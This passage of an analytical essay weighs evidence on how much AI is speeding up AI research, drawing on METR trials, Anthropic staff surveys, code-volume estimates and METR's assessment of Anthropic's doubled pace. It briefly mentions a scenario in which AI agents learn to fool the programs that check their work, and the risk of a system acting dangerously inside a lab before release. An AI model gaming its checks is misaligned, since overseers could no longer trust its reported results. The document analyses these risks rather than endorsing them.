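*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, starts with how long people and organisations take to change. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, less than two weeks after AI 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. In areas where mistakes are dangerous, they expect adoption to lag decades behind invention. The essay has no progress multiplier, and its forecast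 doesn't depend on a research loop.

One way to test whether a position depends on the loop is to assume that automated research does speed up AI progress, and see whether the position still holds. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan come close to doing this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously enough that their new research organisation, STABL, will measure it as part of its work. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will.

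Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Suppose that discovery takes four years and trials take eight. AI that makes discovery 5 times as fast would cut the total from 12 years to 8.8, and AI that makes it 250 times as fast would cut the total to about 8. On these numbers, going from AI 2027's superhuman coder to its superintelligent AI researcher would bring a new drug to patients only about nine months sooner. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat the length of trials as fixed. They ask how regulators could make testing faster, for instance with simulated trials, and argue that progress in AI won't do this on its own.

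Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that the loop is as far along as tests suggest. Most tests of AI's research skill use tasks with answers that a computer can check, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This is evidence that AI cannot yet do a researcher's whole job. It is much weaker evidence against a smaller speedup, because a superhuman coder could raise the multiplier to 5 even if humans still chose every experiment and wrote every paper.

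The argument about institutions is convincing for anything that has to pass through hospitals, courts or ordinary firms. It is less reassuring in a scenario like AI 2027, where the most important events happen inside the company that builds the AI. OpenBrain puts each new model to work on its own research within days, without needing approval from regulators or customers. A system that could act dangerously from inside the company could do so before society adopted it. Slow adoption alone does not protect against such risks. Kapoor and colleagues favour many kinds of defence against them, above all making society better able to absorb shocks.

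The two sides would disagree even without the loop. Kokotajlo and his co-writers think AI would transform the economy within a decade even if the loop were held back, whereas Kapoor and colleagues expect institutions to slow such changes. Better measurements of AI research would not settle that disagreement, because it concerns how quickly AI changes the economy outside the laboratory.

### Scenarios that begin with a pace

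Scenario sets for policymakers often avoid estimating a multiplier by offering several futures side by side. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five "plausible and stretching" scenarios for officials to test policies against. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, also has five scenarios, which it charts by the speed of AI progress and the concentration of AI development, though it cautions that neither axis is precisely defined. At the slow end, a shortage of data stalls progress and AI agents learn to fool the programs that check their work, while at the fast end there is an intelligence explosion.

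In these scenarios, the writers choose the speed of progress before the story begins. Removing the research loop would eliminate the fastest scenario and leave the slowest unchanged. Choosing speeds in advance suits a government that wants a policy to work in all five futures, but it doesn't help one that has to decide which future to spend most of its money on. That government needs to know how likely each future is, which depends on the multipliers.

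| Work | Assumed speedup | Where the number comes from | What the loop does | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 10x in software, about 5.5x overall | Past trend, plus a judgment about 100 million AI researchers | Turns human-level AI into superintelligence in about a year | Human-level AI in 2027, superintelligence in the early 2030s |
| Forethought | 60% chance of more than 3 years' progress in one, 20% of more than 10 | Simulation with ranges chosen by judgment | Makes many challenges arrive at once | Slower explosions driven by chips |
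| AI Futures Project, AI 2040 | Held back until 2040; 25x to 600x faster than in 2030 if the deal fails | Estimate of 5x for each tenfold increase in compute | Gives governments a reason for the deal | Very fast economic growth |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | None | | Nothing | The whole argument |
| Kapoor and colleagues | None, but fast progress expected | | May speed up AI much more than its effects | Nearly the whole argument |
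| CFG | Differs by scenario | Chosen in advance | Drives the fastest scenario | The slower scenarios |

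## How much does AI speed up the researchers themselves?

Under the square-root formula, OpenBrain's multipliers of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027 would need labour uplifts of about 2.25x and 9x. Most of that period has now passed, so labour uplift is one of the first quantities in the scenario that we can check against real AI companies. Estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from a slowdown to 12x. Part of that spread reflects large improvements in the models, but much of it comes from measuring different things.

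### Timing people at work

The most direct way to measure this speedup is a trial in which people may use AI for some tasks but not others. METR (2026) describes two such trials with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could do with AI. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

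Models have improved so much since then that the slowdown is mainly of historical interest. The misjudgement still matters because many later estimates rely on people's own impressions of how much AI helps them.

METR began the second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast (interval 0.9 to 1.6). The new developers took 4 percent less time, which makes them 1.04 times as fast (0.9 to 1.2). Both intervals include 1, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

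METR considers both results too low because people who expected a lot from AI avoided the trial. Some refused to do half their work without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people pickier.

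Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of AI's effect. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has one task like that and ten ordinary tasks that each take two hours without AI and 4 percent less with it. All the work takes 40 hours without AI and about 21 with it, a speedup of 1.9x. If the developer submits only the ordinary tasks, the trial measures a speedup of 1.04x. METR thinks this kind of selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, but the developers missing from the trial are the keenest users of AI, who probably have the most in common with the staff of an AI company.

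Agents also made the time per task hard to define, because many developers now start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs.

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model). METR randomly assigned them to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

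The pilot measured how much faster people worked with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6, and nobody in it worked without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast at this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. The task also suits AI unusually well, because a script's running time gives a clear score after every change, while much of a researcher's work has no such score.

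### Asking the staff

Anthropic has published several surveys of its own employees, and their estimates have risen quickly. In an earlier system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), quoted by LessWrong commenter wunan, heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. The 4x for Mythos Preview was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. By October, the average in informal polls was about 12x.

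Outside reviewers have repeatedly criticised these surveys. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was too small, the survey was poorly framed, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

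In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what question had produced the 4x figure. Staff might have compared their output with what they would produce without AI, or estimated how long that week's tasks would have taken by hand. They might also have imagined having four times as many colleagues, which would help much less than working four times as fast because a larger team has to coordinate. Greenblatt's own low-confidence guess for April 2026 was a labour uplift of about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. He suspected that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the definition put the uplift closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

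Anthropic's own figures suggest that the 4x was not a labour uplift. The company estimated that doubling its overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it observed, or roughly 40x. Under the half-and-half assumptions, a 40x labour uplift would make overall progress 3.7 times as fast, rather than twice as fast. Either Anthropic thinks labour matters far less than most outside models assume, or its survey measured something looser than labour uplift.

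The 12x estimate is even looser. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that staff used emoji reactions on Slack to vote on how much faster Anthropic's most capable internal model made them at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Large speedups on work that wasn't worth doing before would inflate the average.

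Anthropic's surveys differed in wording, respondents and model, so the rise in reported uplift from 4x to 12x can't show that the actual uplift tripled. If Anthropic had asked the same people the same question every few months, the trend would be informative even if every answer was too high.

### Counting code

Companies can estimate the speedup by counting code instead of relying on opinions. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It said this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

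Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the figure is nevertheless informative. His argument starts with two kinds of work, coding and everything else, and assumes that each took half of a researcher's time before AI. It also assumes that research output is the square root of one times the square root of the other, and that AI helps only with coding. Eight times as much code then gives

labour uplift = √8 × √1 ≈ 2.8

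The square roots assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and other work. Kwa shows that a lower elasticity hardly reduces the uplift. When extra code is of little use without more thinking, reading and planning, researchers move their time to that other work. They could then have produced 8 times as much code only if AI had made them much more than 8 times as fast at coding, and a speedup that large frees a great deal of time. When code substitutes well for other work, researchers spend nearly all day coding, so a smaller speedup explains the same output.

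These effects almost cancel when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4 (e squared), which is very close to 8. They no longer cancel at higher volumes, and Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that its engineers' daily code in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The table applies Kwa's formula to factors of 8 and 45.

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Coding speedup needed for 8x the code | Labour uplift at 8x | Coding speedup needed for 45x the code | Labour uplift at 45x |
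|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 2.7x | 550x | 3.7x |
| 0.7 | 13x | 2.8x | 116x | 4.9x |
| 1 | 8x | 2.8x | 45x | 6.7x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 2.9x | 23x | 12x |

Taken at face value, the 45x is therefore compatible with almost any labour uplift from 4x to 12x.

Even for the 8x figure, the result depends heavily on the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa chose half because that was roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked, and acknowledges that a fuller analysis should vary it. The uplift falls to 1.9x with a share of 30 percent and rises to 4.3x with 70 percent, a far wider range than the elasticity produces.

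The uplift also depends on how valuable the extra code is. AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than the code behind a large training run. Kwa models this by giving important code a third of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, which lowers the uplift to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers using AI added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the 8x increase in code by 1.83 leaves 4.4x, which lowers the uplift to about 2x.

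Some of the code may have hardly any value. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. People may also write code because it has become fun. He still thinks the uplift is likely above 2x and considers about 2.5x a reasonable central estimate, partly because AI probably helps with other work too. A 1.3x speedup on everything except coding would raise the original 2.8x to 3.2x.

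Nate Rush, also at METR, finds 2x plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the 8x shrinks to about 2.7x, and the square root of 2.7 is only 1.6. Rush's discounts are guesses, but no public data contradicts them. Anthropic could check both discounts by having engineers review a random sample of merged code.

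Both corrections are probably larger for the 45x figure. Code per engineer rose more than fivefold between the second and third quarters, and useful code is unlikely to have risen as much. As Kwa notes, researchers who produce code very quickly no longer have time to read it, so they are less able to prevent bloat. The average per engineer can also rise because a few people run many agents. With Rush's discounts, the 45x becomes 15x, whose square root is 3.9x.

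### Counting tasks

In the same filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. The volume of code can more than quadruple while that share rises only slightly. If engineers keep writing as much by hand as before and AI adds the rest, a tenfold rise in total code gives AI a share of 90 percent, and a 45-fold rise gives it 98 percent. Neither the share nor the volume measures how much more research gets done.

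Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development gives a broader estimate. Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the 26 percent figure depends on what they counted as leading it. Those criteria are less likely to explain the steep rise, if the rating method stayed the same.

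If AI did 26 percent of the work with no human time and people did the rest at their old speed, the labour uplift would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35x. The real figure could be higher, because AI also helps with the 74 percent that people lead. It could be lower if supervision takes much of the time saved, or if some of the work that Claude led would never have been worth a person's time. Greenblatt similarly argues that AI that does 90 percent of the work can provide far less than a tenfold uplift, because people spend time learning enough about a task to direct it.

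OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at the research tasks that staff give them. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that in October, agents working without any help completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

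Suppose a task would take a person three hours, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the person does the whole task by hand, so the time saved depends on how often the agent succeeds.

| Success rate | Average time per task | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.75 hours | 1.1x |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4x |
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7x |

If instructing and checking took an hour, the speedup at a 46 percent success rate would be only 1.15x. The example leaves out partial successes, which often save time, and the chance to do something else while the agent works. Someone who splits their time equally between the easiest and hardest kinds of task gets a 1.5x speedup overall, because the hard ones still take nearly as long as before.

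Longer tasks need more supervision. According to Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still required at least one human intervention, and people at OpenAI still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI also reported that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that available compute had also grown substantially, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from agents. OpenAI also hasn't shown that 3.1 times as much agent runtime produces proportionally more science.

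### Testing the models by themselves

Capability tests avoid the problems with human behaviour because they test the model alone. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

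A longer horizon raises uplift by letting a researcher hand over larger pieces of work and check on them less often. But a 27-fold longer horizon doesn't make a researcher 27 times as productive. METR measures the horizon mostly on software tasks with answers it can check, and the model fails half of the tasks of that length. When researchers use the model in their own work, someone has to find those failures.

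Passing an automatic check is also a lower standard than doing the job. A March 2026 study summarised in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that passed the tests in a standard benchmark. The gap has not closed since then. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

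Tests of research judgement are rarer. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. If AI is getting better at these decisions, Kwa's assumption that it helps only with coding will increasingly understate the uplift. The experiment doesn't show how much time Claude's suggestions save or how often researchers follow them.

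### What range does the evidence support?

For early 2026, a labour uplift of about 1.2x to 2x fits most of the evidence. The raw trial results fall at or below the bottom of that range and are probably too low. Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55x falls within it. The 2x that people reported in a METR survey is a reasonable upper end, because the developers in 2025 overestimated how much AI sped them up. For Anthropic in mid-2026, Rush's discounts and Kwa's central estimate suggest about 1.6x to 2.5x, and perhaps 3x if AI helped much with work other than coding.

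The estimates for the autumn are further apart. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, bases an estimate of the uplift on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If AI caused this, Cotra puts the speedup in software progress at 2x to 3x, and squaring that to convert it to labour gives 4x to 9x. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at about 10x.

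Cotra notes that this estimate is surprisingly close to the 12x from the Slack polls, but the agreement is weak support for either number. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace had been 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Under the half-and-half assumptions, those paces correspond to labour uplifts of 2.6x and 25x, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Because the estimate could have fallen anywhere in that range, it could have matched almost any survey result.

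The other evidence suggests a lower figure. If the October polls were as inflated as Greenblatt thought the March survey was, the 12x becomes 4.7x. The code figures give 3.9x with Rush's discounts and 6.7x without them. The pilot with Fable 5 suggests roughly 2x to 3x on a task that suits AI, but Anthropic has since surpassed that model internally. For Anthropic's research staff in late 2026, a range of 2.5x to 8x seems fair, most likely around 4x or 5x.

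Nearly all of these estimates come from one company and depend on someone's guess about how much to discount its numbers, so they are not independent. OpenAI's success rates are compatible with a similar uplift or a much smaller one. Typical researchers elsewhere probably gain less, because they have only public models and smaller budgets for running them. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

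If experiment compute stays the same, the square-root formula converts a labour uplift of 2.5x to 8x into a progress multiplier of 1.6 to 2.8. *AI 2027* puts the multiplier at 2 to 3 in January 2027, so its early multipliers look somewhat high but not unreasonable. Its superhuman coder has a multiplier of 5, which would require a labour uplift of about 25x under the same formula. That is several times the most likely value for any company today.

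## Is AI progress as a whole going faster, and is AI the cause?

More productive researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because experiments and training runs may still limit the pace. A more direct test of the research loop is whether a company's models improve faster than they used to. The best evidence on this is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, which estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before. METR was less sure how much of the change was due to AI, and outside researchers have since disputed its answer.

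### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the review occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

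METR disclosed some weaknesses in the arrangement. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is uncertain how far these gains carry over to broader work. A model can improve quickly at problems with a checkable answer but more slowly at deciding which problems are worth solving.

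Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Its August risk report described a significant speedup from AI that was still below 2x. METR also read a private version, which according to Brinsa gave a central estimate just under 2x. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speedup above 2x plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speedup of 1.97x.

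METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold in the company's safety policy. METR (2026) had objected in its review of the February risk report that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

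### A steeper line on the capabilities index

METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Such an index uses benchmark scores to estimate both how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees got access to it, so it could include models that Anthropic never released.

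In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the new slope at about 29 points a year, which implies an old slope of about 15. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* equates 7 points on Epoch's index with a tripling of algorithmic efficiency. If AECI uses the same scale, a year of progress was equivalent to an 11-fold increase in effective compute at the old pace and a 95-fold increase at the new pace.

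The 95 percent interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

The assumptions matter so much partly because benchmarks saturate. When a model gets nearly full marks on most tests, its place on the index depends on the few it still fails and on how much harder those are than the rest. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that most benchmarks are already below Mythos Preview's level, which makes the model's score less certain.

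When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

#### A lasting change or a single jump?

One unusually good model could explain the 29-point rise without a lasting speedup. If Anthropic's models had kept improving by 15 points a year and one model had added a one-time gain of 14, the index would have risen 29 points that year but would rise only 15 the next. Mythos Preview is the obvious candidate for such a jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that it belonged to a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus line. If its training compute was above trend, later models could return to a slower pace.

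This explanation is still possible if we consider only public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule it out because they continue along the steeper line. Adding recent internal models also raised the estimate to 1.9x, from about 1.7x in an earlier Anthropic system card.

However, a jump and a steeper slope can occur together. dprkay refitted METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by faster progress, and found a reasonable match with a slope 1.63 times the old one. Starting the change ten weeks later, to give researchers time to learn to use the new model, gave 1.69. dprkay thinks the pace was about 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently.

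The table converts each estimate into a rate of software progress, on the assumption that software used to provide half of all progress and that training compute has kept growing at its old rate.

| Analysis | Overall pace compared with before | Software progress compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| METR, main analysis | 1.9x (1.5 to 2.8) | 2.8x (2.0 to 4.6) |
| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x | 1.2x to 4.8x |
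| METR, all developers included | 1.4x | 1.8x |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos | 1.63x | 2.3x |
| dprkay, jump and a ten-week delay | 1.69x | 2.4x |

All of the central estimates imply that the pace has changed. But the public data alone would support a pace of about 1.4x to 1.9x, and METR also used evidence it could not publish to reach its figure of 2x.

### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts.

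Of the details that outside readers can't see, the estimates of algorithmic progress would probably be the most useful. They could show whether Anthropic's software was improving faster without relying on benchmarks or on an assumption about software's share of progress. The details about bottlenecks would help readers judge whether progress can keep accelerating. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't see which bottlenecks METR considered or how close they were.

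Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a method that doubled one company's pace would be valuable to its rivals, but it applies most strongly to the evidence that outsiders need.

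Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the question either. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. A check of how Anthropic divided compute between capabilities and safety was also planned, but Anthropic dropped it before METR had reached any conclusion.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

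METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. It thought other factors had played a large role in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher preferred an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

Anthropic's explanation has changed over the year. When the index first began rising faster, with Mythos Preview, the company credited advances made by human researchers. That could have been right at the time, because a model's score reflects the research that went into building it. Any effect of Mythos's own help with research would have appeared only in the scores of later models.

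METR, which had Anthropic's internal data on training compute to compare with the scores, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute could still have grown a great deal, but if it grew no faster than before, it contributed the same amount to each year's progress as before, and the extra progress must have come from elsewhere.

Hiring is one possible explanation. Two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. If Anthropic had twice as many researchers as its earlier growth would have given it, then under Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on labour, software progress would be about 1.5 times as fast and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. If overall progress had doubled in speed, hiring would account for a meaningful part of the increase, but less than a quarter.

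#### A training method that arrived late

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger's running thread that now includes a response to METR's report, offers a different explanation. Progress at the frontier of Epoch's index also became about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models. That speedup came almost entirely from OpenAI. The rate of progress of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025.

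OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a similar amount, and the second speedup did not add to the first. nostalgebraist suggests that both may have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which Anthropic may have adopted later. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speedup, because agents were not good enough then.

This fits several of METR's findings. METR lists an unusually slow period before late 2025 as a reason its estimate could be too high, and it accepts that non-AI factors were important at the start. The continued fast pace since then is also weaker evidence that AI is the cause than it seems. OpenAI's faster pace after 2024 held roughly steady without much help from agents, so a new training method can apparently raise the pace for a long time.

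But this explanation leaves room for a growing contribution from AI. A late-arriving method could have doubled the pace in 2025, and AI could have kept it there in 2026 as the easy gains from that method ran out. METR describes something like this when it attributes the current pace mostly to AI. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so outsiders have only METR's judgment to weigh against nostalgebraist's comparison. An AI share of 80 percent seems possible on the public evidence, but so does a share below half.

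### Did extra research compute do part of the work?

METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training. Experiments use compute too, and on 28 November Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that this reduces AI's share to less than 50 percent. His argument starts from Greenblatt's formula:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

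Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. They now have more experiments worth running, so each additional chip is worth more to the company than before. If the price of compute and the value of progress stay the same, the company should keep adding chips until it has K times as many. Software progress then becomes

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour provides 55 percent of the gain and compute 45 percent. Applying that split to METR's 80 percent gives AI 44 percent of the acceleration and research compute 36 percent, with 20 percent left for everything else.

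The difference matters for the progress multiplier. In METR's central figures, the overall pace doubles and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed, so AI alone raises the pace to 1.8x. If software provides half of all progress, software progress must be 2.6 times as fast to produce that increase.

| | Labour uplift needed | Research compute compared with its old trend | Progress multiplier on fixed compute |
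|---|---|---|---|
| Labour does all the work | 5.7x | Unchanged | 2.6x |
| Research compute rises in step | 2.6x | 2.6x | 1.7x |

Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition holds compute fixed, so in the second case Anthropic's multiplier would be 1.7. *AI 2027* gives a range of 2 to 3 for January 2027, which puts 1.7 below the range and 2.6 in its upper half.

METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made them worth buying, METR could reasonably credit AI with both the chips and the productivity gains, since the company would have had neither without AI. But a software intelligence explosion needs AI to speed up research without more hardware, so an estimate of that speedup has to exclude the extra chips' contribution.

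#### Objections to the compute argument

The weakest assumption is that the price of compute stays the same. A company in a hurry may have to pay much more for additional chips, or take them from training runs and paying customers. It would then add fewer than K times as many chips. If the cost of an extra chip rose 2.5-fold with each doubling of research compute, the split between AI and compute would be about 80 to 20 instead of 55 to 45.

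Anthropic may also have been slow to reallocate its chips. For the split to be 80 to 20, it would have had to make less than a third of the ideal adjustment. Barlark, a website written by AI, summarises Tadepalli's answer in *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026): he would be "shocked" if frontier companies did not think about this allocation constantly. He also rejects giving labour a much larger exponent, because AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute. Some of METR's interviews support him. One researcher said that code was no longer a bottleneck, and that only ideas and compute were.

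Tadepalli's argument shows what a cost-conscious company should have done, but not that Anthropic did it, and the public spending data are ambiguous. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company's compute spending has grown about 4x a year since 2023, compared with 3x for OpenAI. Steady growth at that rate would not explain an acceleration, since Anthropic's spending was already growing that fast before October 2025. Research compute would have to rise above its previous trend to explain one.

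Anthropic's total compute spending seems to have grown faster than 4x a year recently. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development. Compute and infrastructure spending in the third quarter alone was nearly $10 billion, according to You. That is more than twice the quarterly average for the first half, while growth of 4x a year would have made it about 1.7 times that average. However, the two figures may not cover the same costs, and much of the third-quarter spending came too late to affect the models that METR assessed.

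We still need to know how much compute Anthropic used for experiments in each quarter. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies regularly report three things, including compute allocation. Quarterly figures going back to early 2025 would show whether research compute rose above trend when the pace of progress did. Until those are available, Tadepalli's reasoning makes it likely that extra research compute contributed to the faster pace, and his 36 percent is a fair estimate of how much it contributed if Anthropic had no serious shortage of chips.

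### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra's estimate of a labour uplift of about 10x comes from working backwards from METR's findings. Each step adds an assumption.

1. The pace of effective compute growth has doubled, as the index suggests.
2. AI caused all or most of this, and training compute grew no faster than before. Software progress must then be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 because the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
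3. Labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute also stayed on its old trend. This gives an uplift of 4x to 9x.
4. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate. The uplift therefore has to keep rising to hold the new pace, which brings it to about 10x.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain. Tadepalli's argument applies to the third step. If experiment compute had risen in proportion to labour, a threefold software speedup would need an uplift of 3x instead of 9x.

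The fourth step can have a much larger effect than Cotra assigns to it. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year and progress then became three times as fast. After six months, efficiency would be three times higher than on the old trend. With a returns parameter of 1, each improvement would then take three times as much research effort. The company would need three times the effort to go three times as fast, and three times more again because the ideas are harder to find, which makes nine times in all. If only labour rose, the uplift would have to be 9², or 81x.

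| Software progress compared with before | Uplift at first | After six months, r = 2 | After six months, r = 1 | After six months, r = 1, research compute rises in step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4x | 7x | 12x | 3.5x |
| 2.5x | 6x | 14x | 32x | 6x |
| 3x | 9x | 27x | 81x | 9x |

An uplift of 32x or 81x is far above anything even Anthropic's staff reported. So if METR is right that the pace has doubled, AI labour is unlikely to be the whole cause, unless ideas are getting harder to find only slowly. More research compute would close most of the gap. So would a new training method that made new easy improvements available, as nostalgebraist suspects, or a true pace closer to 1.4x. Cotra's calculation is better evidence that something besides labour contributed than it is for any particular uplift.

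The timing also weakens the comparison with the 12x from Anthropic's staff polls. Staff were rating the best internal model they had in October, but the gains on the index up to October came from earlier research done with weaker models.

### Do other companies and public records show the same thing?

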